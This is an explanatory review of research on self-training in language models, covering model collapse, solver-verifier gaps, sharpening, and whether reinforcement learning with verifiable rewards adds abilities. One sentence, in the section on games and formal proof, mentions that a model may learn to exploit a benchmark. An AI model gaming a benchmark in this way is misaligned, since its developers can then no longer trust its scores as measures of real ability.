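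Finite samples add random noise in every round, but the share of outside data can still shrink to zero without causing collapse. Zenil and colleagues give an example with an outside share of 1/(t+2) and a sample of (t+2)² items. The first round has 4 items, of which 2 on average come from outside. The hundredth has 10,201, of which about 101 come from outside. Although the share falls, the number of outside items rises, and the expected squared error goes to zero. The sample has to grow because, with a fixed size, each round would add about as much noise as the last while the correction got weaker, and errors could build up much as the earlier versions described.

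### Replacing data and accumulating it

Research on model collapse had already gone through a similar correction. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the concept to work by Shumailov and colleagues. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

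The best-known collapse results came from loops in which each generation's outputs replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when the new outputs were added to the old data, including the original human data.

Suppose the resampling model starts from 100 items and each round adds 100 outputs to the pool, with the next model learning from the whole pool. The newest outputs make up half of the pool after the first round, a third after the second and a quarter after the third, so their random errors count for less each round. Round n removes 1/(100(n+1)²) of the diversity, and all rounds together remove about 0.6%, even if they continue forever. If new outputs replace old ones instead, 63% is gone after 100 rounds.

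Accumulation means training each model on more data than the last. In this example, the pool is 101 times its original size after 100 rounds. Later researchers therefore studied a variant in which the pool grows but each model trains on only a sample of it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that test error levels off in this case too. But the same review describes one set of stability guarantees that requires an accurate first model and a high proportion of real data in every round. It also describes a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

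These findings may differ partly because researchers define model collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues identified at least four phenomena that people call model collapse, and studied one of them, test error that grows without limit. Synthetic data can do lasting harm to a model even if its error stays bounded. How much real data a loop needs is still an open question, and the answer depends on what counts as collapse.

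None of this work bears directly on whether self-training can make a model better. In these theorems, success means staying close to the original data, so the best case is a model that doesn't get worse. They also mostly leave out the selection of outputs, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues listed human filtering as a subject for future work.

### What computation can add

The data-processing inequality is the broadest of the three results because it also covers filtered outputs, as long as the filter adds no outside information. But it limits only information, and a learner can become much more capable without receiving more of it.

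The number 8,633, for example, completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97. In the theorem's sense, someone who knows the number already has all the information about its factors, but they still have to compute them. A model's training data likewise imply many things that the model hasn't worked out. The theorem doesn't show how many there are or how much computation it would take to reach them.

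Zenil and colleagues ran a search experiment to make this point. They built a collection of 11,250 rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, chose 48 as targets, and revealed only the first 16 digits of each target's sequence. A program then searched longer and longer rules for ones that fitted those digits. Accuracy on the next 64 digits rose as the search widened. At the widest setting, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained only to predict the next digit from the same 16 digits.

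So the same evidence supported much better predictions once the program could search further. Part of the advantage came from the researchers, though, because the collection always included the right rule. A system without such a collection would have to come up with candidate rules itself.

A model in a closed loop can use extra computation to become more accurate. Suppose it is choosing between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers 101 times, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and training on the majority answer can make the model that accurate on a single try. This requires no outside information because the model already favored the right answer, and repeated sampling showed which answer it favored. If the model had been right only 40% of the time, the same procedure would have made it wrong about 98% of the time, and the data-processing inequality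 allows either outcome.

### Why games and formal proof escape

In Go, the rules determine which moves lead to a win. A program that has the rules therefore has all the information it needs to play perfectly, and the data-processing inequality does not limit its skill below that level. It still needs computation, which self-play provides. Similarly, the axioms and rules of inference determine whether a proof is valid, so a model can improve at proving theorems without any new facts about the world.

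The results about imitation don't apply to self-play either. A self-play program learns to favor moves that led to wins, rather than to reproduce its average game. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players.

Outside such formal systems, a few fixed rules don't determine the right answer. If existing data don't show whether a drug has side effects, a system can't find out by reasoning and would have to run a trial. Zenil and colleagues count experiments, measurements and trusted performance tests as outside checks too. They also warn that such checks can fail. A proof checker may verify the wrong statement, and a model may learn to exploit a benchmark.

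### How the paper changed

This favorable view of outside checks is new. Earlier versions dismissed most of them, arguing that no perfect verifier exists for language or for reasoning about the physical world, that a learned verifier would collapse along with the model, and that a simple fixed test would encourage cheating. The table lists this change and others.

| Issue | Earlier versions | September 2026 revision |
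|---|---|---|
| Outside data | The share must stay above some minimum, or the model collapses | The share can shrink to zero if the corrections add up |
| Preference for simple explanations | Lets a program escape the data-processing inequality | Helps a search find what the data already imply, within the same limit |
| Useful outside checks | Formal, executable environments | Also experiments, measurements and trusted performance tests |
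| Scope | All current statistical deep learning | The specific loops that the equations describe |
| Main conclusion | Fully autonomous self-training leads to an "implosion", not an explosion | Training a model to match its own outputs does not in itself improve it |

Zenil and colleagues now describe the claims in the first two rows as too strong. The mixing model refutes the claim about outside data. For the other claim, they had argued in an earlier version that when a program searches for explanations by trying short ones first, this ordering adds outside information, so the search could learn more about the world than its data contained. But the ordering is the same whatever the world is like, so it can't carry information about which world is the real one, though it may still guide the search very well.

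The revision also drops an assumption that connected the mathematics to the intelligence explosion. Earlier versions equated autonomy with relying on one's own outputs, so a system that needed no people would also have no outside evidence. The revision separates independence from people from isolation from evidence. An AI system could work without human help while reading instruments, running experiments and submitting proofs to a checker, and none of the results about closed loops would apply to it.

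The change was partly in emphasis. Before September, the paper already called its impossibility result conditional and excluded systems with fixed axioms or lasting contact with outside data. But it also argued that strong forms of recursive self-improvement would have to meet the condition, so readers could reasonably take it as a proof that those forms would fail.

### Loops in which the model judges itself

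The theorems still don't fully support the revised thesis. Zenil and colleagues apply it to closed loops, where the model judges its own answers, but their results on imitation and resampling assume that nobody judges the answers. A model that grades its own answers and trains on the best ones isn't copying its own distribution or sampling from it at random, so neither result applies. Only the data-processing inequality applies, and it doesn't rule out gains from computation.

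They offer an argument instead of a proof for these loops. If a model supplies both the answers and the grades, a rising score may mean only that its answers and grades agree more often. They have some indirect evidence that related models make related mistakes. They had 26 versions of existing language models predict sequences of digits, and compared the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. These parts were more alike for models from the same family (a correlation of 0.47) than for models from different families (0.29). A judge from the same family might therefore miss the errors that are most important to catch. But they chose this comparison after running another one, describe it as exploratory, and didn't have any of the models judge answers.

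Zenil and colleagues also say that a system would count against their thesis if it only matched distributions and had no independent evaluation, yet kept making discoveries across changing subjects that outsiders could verify. No experiment so far has produced such a system, but the experiments were short and used small models. Whether a model can keep learning from its own judgement depends on how large its solver-verifier gap is and how long the gap lasts during training.

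## Why do gains shrink when a model grades its own work?

A model that trains on answers it has graded itself improves only if its grades favour right answers over wrong ones. Several research groups have tried to measure how much better models are at judging answers than at producing them, and how that advantage changes during training. It usually runs out within a few rounds.

### Measuring the gap

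Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the solver-verifier gap into a number, which they call the generation-verification gap. They sample many answers from a model, have a verifier score them, keep the answers that score well, and calculate

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers.

If the next model reproduces the mix of kept answers exactly, its accuracy rises by exactly the gap.

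In the train problem, three of the eight answers were right, so accuracy was 37.5%. Suppose the model grades these answers itself, always rejecting the single 450 but always accepting the more common wrong answer, 90. It keeps seven answers, three of them right, so the gap is 42.9% − 37.5%, or 5.4 points. The next model answers only 72 or 90. Its verifier accepts both, so the gap is zero and the model plateaus with most of its answers wrong.

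Suppose instead that the verifier makes random mistakes, accepting every right answer and a random 40% of the wrong ones. Each round then multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.5, so accuracy rises from 37.5% to 60%, then 79%, then 90%. Gains still shrink, but only because fewer mistakes remain. A plateau well below 100% accuracy therefore suggests that the verifier keeps accepting the same wrong answers.

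The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, which puts strong models at a disadvantage because they make few errors. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement and averages the results.

### Where models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured both quantities on the school arithmetic test GSM8K in 21 models without chat training. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model grade each answer once. The smallest models had almost no gap when they reasoned before grading, even though they solved some of the problems. In the Qwen-1.5 family, with grades from 1 to 10, the relative gap was about 3% for the model with 1.8 billion weights and 15% for the one with 72 billion. They conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used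 in pretraining, though the pattern was unreliable in chat-trained models.

Most models, whatever their size, gained almost no accuracy on trivia questions from filtering their answers by their own grades, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Qwen-2-72B, for example, answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering added less than one point.

On small 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the answers most models approved were not usefully more accurate than their answers overall, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2-72B was the clearest exception, with 9% of all its answers correct and 26% of those it approved. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of graded mathematics during pretraining but very little sudoku checking. A model may therefore gain nothing from grading its own work, even on a task that is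 easy to check in theory.

The researchers then ran repeated rounds with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion weights. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size. The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than their gaps allowed, because they also learned to put answers in the required format, which was a one-time gain.

A further test helps explain why the gap closed. Over several rounds, the 7B model became less likely to produce even one right answer in many tries. The decline disappeared with an answer key as the verifier but remained with Qwen-1.5-72B. Song and colleagues conclude that the model settles on wrong answers that the verifier accepts, as in the example with 90. The collapse under majority voting is a more extreme case of the same problem.

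### Sharpening

A model cannot gain information about the world by grading its own work, because of the data-processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute the gains to "hidden knowledge", or answers that a model already rates highly but has trouble finding.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First" it splits evenly between three continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After "Let" it writes the same continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step (greedy decoding) starts with "First" and misses the most likely answer. Long answers have too many possibilities to search, but calculating the probability of any one answer is easy. The model is therefore better at scoring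 answers than at finding the best one, even when it isn't prompted to act as a judge.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their theory uses the simplest such score, log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the top-scoring response with probability at least 1 − δ.

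The number of samples needed for sharpening depends on how often the original model already produces the top response to each prompt. If p is the probability of that response, the coverage coefficient is the average of 1/p over all prompts. If p is 1/2 for half the prompts and 1/1,000 for the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, almost all of it due to the prompts with the lower probability. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs samples at least roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Sampling N responses and fine-tuning on the likeliest comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer samples, but the proof requires extra assumptions about the model.

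This kind of sharpening stops having any effect once the model always gives the original model's most likely response. Its accuracy is then the share of prompts on which that response is correct, which the theory does not predict.

Huang and colleagues found that picking the most likely of 50 responses beat ordinary random sampling for every model and task they tried. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. They then trained two models on responses chosen this way. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on MATH, in relative terms, than its original version with greedy decoding, but only 2% more accurate on GSM8K. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. In a few cases, drawing more samples lowered accuracy, partly because the most likely responses were often short ones that skipped the reasoning.

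### A model of the plateau

Neither account predicts the shape of the curve from round to round. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Crescent, proposed equations for it in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. The equations track two quantities.

- Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average of −log π(y|x) when the model writes one response to each question. It is low when the model gives its own responses high probability.
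- Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for selected responses. The model writes 16 responses to each question and grades them, and the training program discards those with low grades and picks the one with the lowest uncertainty per token.

The gap is G = U_s − U_v. Training on the selected responses pulls the solver towards them, and the selected responses improve somewhat as well. Sun and colleagues assume that a single driving term E, which depends on the gap, controls both changes:

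dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

Here t is training time, and α and β are the rates at which the two uncertainties respond. The researchers approximate E as kG − b, where k and b are constants, and assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up.

In the simplest case, b is zero and training stops only when the gap closes. If solver uncertainty starts at 1.0 and verifier uncertainty at 0.7, the gap starts at 0.3. With α = 3 and β = 1, each 0.03 drop in solver uncertainty comes with a 0.01 drop in verifier uncertainty, so the gap closes by 0.02. Closing the whole gap therefore lowers solver uncertainty by 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45, to 0.55. The gap shrinks exponentially because its rate of change is proportional to its size.

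| Times the gap has halved | Solver uncertainty | Verifier uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.625 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.606 | 0.569 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |

Each halving takes equally long, so each equal stretch of training brings half the improvement of the one before. In general, the final solver uncertainty is

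U_s(start) − α/(α − β) × (G(start) − b/k).

If b is positive, training stalls while a gap of b/k remains, and the model never uses that part of its advantage.

The limit depends heavily on how fast the verifier improves. In the next table, the starting point and α = 3 stay the same, and only β changes.

| Verifier's rate, β | Total fall in solver uncertainty | Final solver uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
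| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With β at zero, the solver can only catch up with the verifier's starting level. As β approaches α, the limit moves further away but the gap takes longer to close, and if β equalled α, it would never close. Above 2.1, the formula gives a negative uncertainty, which is impossible, so the equations must break down before then.

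The plateau in the equations follows from the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier, so the equations don't prove that self-training must plateau. The height of the plateau depends on the verifier. A model that always wrote the same wrong solution would have an uncertainty of zero, so low uncertainty doesn't mean that a model is right.

### How well the model fits

Sun and colleagues trained four small models from the Phi and Llama families for ten passes through the training questions. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in both uncertainties and the gap, on MATH and GSM8K. The model's accuracy on the training questions, whose answers it never saw, rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K.

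A good fit is limited evidence for the model, because many processes that level off look roughly exponential and Sun and colleagues chose the constants to match each run. Their finding that the gap's rate of change is proportional to its size, apart from a constant, is true of any exponential curve. They describe the model as phenomenological, meaning that it summarises how training behaves without deriving that behaviour from how neural networks learn.

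Lower uncertainty also did not always mean higher accuracy. When Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini graded MATH answers as true or false, both uncertainty and accuracy fell after several passes, as the models became more confident in wrong answers. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the selected responses became less accurate than ordinary ones after eight passes, perhaps because the selection rule favoured long, repetitive text.

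The researchers tested whether a better verifier raises the limit by replacing some of the selected responses with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, final accuracy rose by about 1 point for Phi-4-mini and 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where the small models were already nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V3, accuracy hardly changed for Phi-4-mini and fell slightly for Llama-3.2-3B. These results agree with the theory, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied answers, not grades, so the small models may simply have learned from a better solver.

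### Do verifiers keep up?

If the verifier sets the ceiling, improving the verifier should raise it. Song and colleagues found one easy way to do this. Different grading prompts lead to different mistakes, and keeping only answers that passed three kinds of grading raised Qwen-2-72B's gap from about 2.5 points to 3.7. A larger verifier also widened the gap for a given solver, but a larger solver narrowed it for a given verifier because its mistakes were harder to spot. A verifier therefore has to improve just to keep the same advantage over an improving solver. In the repeated rounds described above, the gap closed even though the verifier was the model being trained and so could have improved at grading.

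*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, offers a more direct test. It uses the logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars (Knights and Knaves) on which gemma-3-4b levelled off after three rounds. The model writes eight solutions to each training puzzle and grades each solution 16 times. A solution counts as right if at least 60% of its grades are "correct" and as wrong if at least 60% are "incorrect". The rest are dropped. The model then trains on pairs of a right and a wrong solution. The comparison runs use an answer key to grade the solutions instead.

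The researchers tried four strategies without the answer key.

1. In single-round verification, the model goes through this process once.
2. With revision, the model criticises its solution and rewrites it, up to four times. A training pair consists of a version it judged wrong and the rewrite it then judged right.
3. With iterative training, the model repeats the single-round process on the same puzzles, three times in all.
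4. With a curriculum, the model trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.

The table compares the resulting accuracies with those of two runs that used the answer key. One round with the key reached 46.6%, and a two-stage curriculum with the key reached 53.3%.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Points below one round with the key | Points below two stages with the key |
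|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Single round | 40.7% | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| Revision | 42.2% | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Iterative training | 44.1% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Curriculum | 44.8% | 1.8 | 8.5 |

The study's headline gap of 8 to 13 points is based on the two-stage run. That is a fair comparison for the curriculum, but the smaller gaps are a fairer comparison for single-round verification and revision, which each had only one stage of training.

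Changing the grader partway through gives the clearest evidence that the verifier sets the limit. After one self-graded round, the model's accuracy was 40.7%. A second self-graded round on the same puzzles raised it to 43.3%, whereas a second round graded with the answer key raised it to 53.2%. The model could still learn a lot from its own solutions, but it could no longer identify the useful ones by grading them itself. The 0.8-point gain from the third self-graded round may not be real. It appeared with only one of the four grading thresholds that the researchers tried, and with the others accuracy ended below the second-round figure.

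The verifier did improve during training, though. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* includes a check on 100 solutions, half of them right. Before training, gemma-3-4b approved 26 of the 50 right solutions and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, little better than guessing. After one round, it approved 31 right and 9 wrong. In the solver-verifier model, this means β was above zero, but the verifier still didn't keep up with the solver. The check covers one small model, one kind of puzzle and a single round, so it's unclear how general the result is.

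### Larger models and revision

The same study repeated the single-round and revision strategies with other models.

| Model | No training | Single round | Revision | One round with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

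Within the Gemma family, self-grading with revision works better as models get larger. The 1B model gained nothing from it, while the 12B model gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 using the answer key. Factors other than size also matter, because Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 2 points from self-grading, compared with 13 using the answer key.

Revision helps only if it fixes more solutions than it breaks. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one rewrite corrected 27 wrong solutions and broke 12 right ones. For the 1B model the two numbers were nearly equal, so its training pairs were largely noise.

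The 12B result is the best evidence in this study that a closed loop can match an outside check, but it covers only one round. The 4B model gained almost 7 more points from a second stage with the answer key, and the 12B model might have gained from one too. The key also helped the 12B model less. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, a round with the key raised its accuracy only from 24.4% to 27.0%.

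### From puzzles to open-ended problems

Each of these puzzles has exactly one solution, a program can check it, and the number of people in the puzzle controls the difficulty. That makes the comparison with an answer key clean, but few tasks that people want AI to improve at have these properties.

The researchers also trained gemma-3-4b on 20,000 self-graded examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on a set of MATH problems and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, and was flat on GSM8K. Doubling the examples to 40,000 added little improvement and lowered two of the scores.

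One suspected reason is that the model can't reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though the experiments couldn't separate this from the effect of using different training questions. Poor grading can't be the whole explanation. On 60 sampled questions from each subject, gemma-3-4b graded 81–89% of solutions correctly on MATH, depending on the prompt, and only 53–60% on the puzzles. Yet it gained far more from the puzzles, likely in part because it started at 76% on the MATH problems and 89% on GSM8K, which left less room to improve.

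The puzzle results are therefore good evidence that a model's own grades can stop providing useful training signal while its answers still contain plenty. The size of the shortfall and the 12B model's near-match may not carry over to other tasks. For proofs and open-ended questions, the shortfall is hard even to measure, because they have no answer key for training a comparison model.

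## Does training against an outside check add abilities or only sharpen old ones?

Grading with an answer key sped up gemma-3-4b's progress on the logic puzzles after it had slowed, but this kind of training can only reward solutions that the model manages to write. If training against a perfect checker also stops at what the model could already do, the limit has a more fundamental cause than poor self-grading.

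### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the debate. Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many tries at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If training only sharpens old abilities, the original version (the base model) should catch up with the trained one once both have enough tries. For mathematics, they compared the two versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with diagrams.

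The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when each model had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, for example, the 32B base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 tries per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The programming and diagram tests showed the same pattern.

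Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

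On held-out problems, training raised the share the model solved in one try by 18 points but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 tries by 5 points. On MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH, the share solved within 256 tries fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. The evidence that training added few abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it destroyed many.

By contrast, a 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning falls short because the model explores only what it is already inclined to write. They present this as a limit of current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with repeated feedback might help.

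### Do rare successes count as abilities?

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough tries it would write any proof by accident. Whether a base model "could already" solve a problem depends on how many tries it is allowed and how it reached the answer.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *BEYOND PASS@k*, argue that pass@k rewards lucky guesses when k is large. One of their test sets has only 30 different answers, so random guessing has a 98.7% chance of hitting the right one within 128 tries. On this set the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% within 8,192 tries.

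Researchers proposed a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. They applied it to five types of mathematics problem, using test questions that differed from the training ones. On average, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. Standard reinforcement learning raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and a variant that keeps outputs more varied raised them to 33.6% and 23.3%.

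Cover@τ shows how brittle the base model's successes are, but it can't show whether training added abilities. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 10% to 90%, the problem starts to count at both thresholds, even though the model could already solve it.

Lucky guesses also can't explain all of the original results. A program has to pass a set of tests, which almost never happens by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also removed 12 AIME problems that looked guessable, and the curves kept a similar shape.

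### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found that prolonged training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains plateaued on others.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory in which the set of solvable problems first shrinks and may later grow. A model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, a training step changes an option's raw score in proportion to

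π × A,

where π is the option's current probability and A is its advantage, meaning how far its average reward exceeds the model's overall average. Suppose a model has three ways to tackle a problem (the numbers are invented).

| | Familiar method | Poor method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it works | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Early share of tries | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Early change in raw score (π × A) | +0.078 | −0.084 | +0.005 |
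| Late share of tries | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Late change in raw score (π × A) | 0 | −0.004 | +0.004 |

Early on, the familiar method's score rises 15 times as fast as the rare method's. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, the rare method becomes less likely even though it works best. Once the model mostly uses the familiar method, that method does no better than the model's average and stops gaining, so the rare method can start to replace it.

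The second stage may never happen. A method the model uses in 1% of its tries is missing from 85% of batches of 16 tries, and if its share falls much further, training may never sample it. Under the theory, training also doesn't push the model to look for a better method if the familiar one always works.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting results to forgetting. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training mostly on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. A model's gains are visible on an unfamiliar task because it has little to forget, but in mathematics and coding, losses on easier problems can hide the gains. A digit classifier is a very simple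 stand-in for a language model, but the explanation fits ProRL's mixed results.

There is also some direct evidence that gains and losses cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed mathematics problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

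Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, is more sceptical about new abilities. Yang compared 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion weights) with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain in single-try accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets.

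Much of the trained models' apparent gain under tight token limits came from finishing more answers within the limit. Yang picked out problems on which the trained models did better with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models' score on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%. One of the 20 trained models was ProRL v2, a successor to the ProRL model. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers. But Yang didn't test the coding problems and unfamiliar tasks on which ProRL reported expanded abilities. The starting models had also learned from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

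### A curriculum with a little teaching

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the boundary deliberately in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They started from a weakness in GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. As with the unanimous majority votes on the AIME problems, the model learns nothing when every reward in the group is the same. It therefore learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group fails, even though it needs to learn to solve such problems.

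If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. In groups of eight, fewer than 1% contain both when the success rate is 1 in 1,000, but about a third do when it is 1 in 20. A little help could therefore give reinforcement learning many more groups to learn from.

Each round of the method has three steps.

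1. The model gets up to 256 tries at each training problem. Researchers sort the problems by how many tries it needs for a first success. "Frontier" problems take between 33 and 256 tries, and "Beyond" problems remain unsolved.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the student trains on them.
3. The student goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems that includes the hard ones but usually also enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

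Cai and colleagues ran three rounds with five models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The table shows pass@256 averaged over the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and MATH500.

| Model | Base | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
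| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Across the five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Qwen3-8B is an exception. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average by 14 points without a teacher and beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. The averages also depend heavily on a few questions, because each AIME has only 30 problems and one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to that test's score.

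Cai and colleagues also counted the problems that each model failed in all 256 tries. Across the five models, the total fell from 538 before training to 350 after. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed 38 others that they had solved before.

Some of these figures conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count of unsolved problems falls from 86 to 38, but the pass@256 scores imply a fall from 53 to 42. The base models also did surprisingly badly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 problems on the first try, compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is built for long reasoning, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 tries. If the prompts or a length limit lowered the base models' scores, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish or format answers. Cai and colleagues don't state a length limit.

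### Does teacher guidance still count as self-training?

The curriculum is partly self-training. The model learns from its own attempts in the reinforcement learning step, but the worked solutions come from another model. Although each student saw only 60 to 103 of these solutions over the three rounds, each solution contains a whole line of reasoning, which is more information than a reward based only on whether the answer was right. The data-processing inequality therefore can't limit the student to what its original training data implied.

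It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the teacher. Cai and colleagues didn't test the same curriculum without the worked solutions, or the worked solutions without reinforcement learning. They also didn't name the teacher. Since imitation alone extended the range of problems a model could solve in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, much of the gain could have come from the teacher.

Yang's experiments with outside help are less encouraging. In a small run with an 8B model, Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical setup of problems the model almost never solved. This changed the model during training, but on new problems Yang found no clear benefit over plain reinforcement learning. Two released models trained with similar help, QuestA and KnowRL, gained at most 1.8 points from problems their starting models couldn't solve.

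Even if the curriculum works as reported, it doesn't show that a model can extend its own boundary unaided. The strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so it would need worked solutions from people, from its own longer searches, or from practice on easier problems that it writes for itself. Cai and colleagues didn't test any of these sources.

### Tasks with many steps

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that could call tools over several turns. On the hardest category of task, the base model was slightly ahead with one try (36.3% to 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it at about four tries and led by 4 percentage points at 64 tries. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning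 Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained models stay ahead as the number of tries grows, across three training algorithms and several small models.

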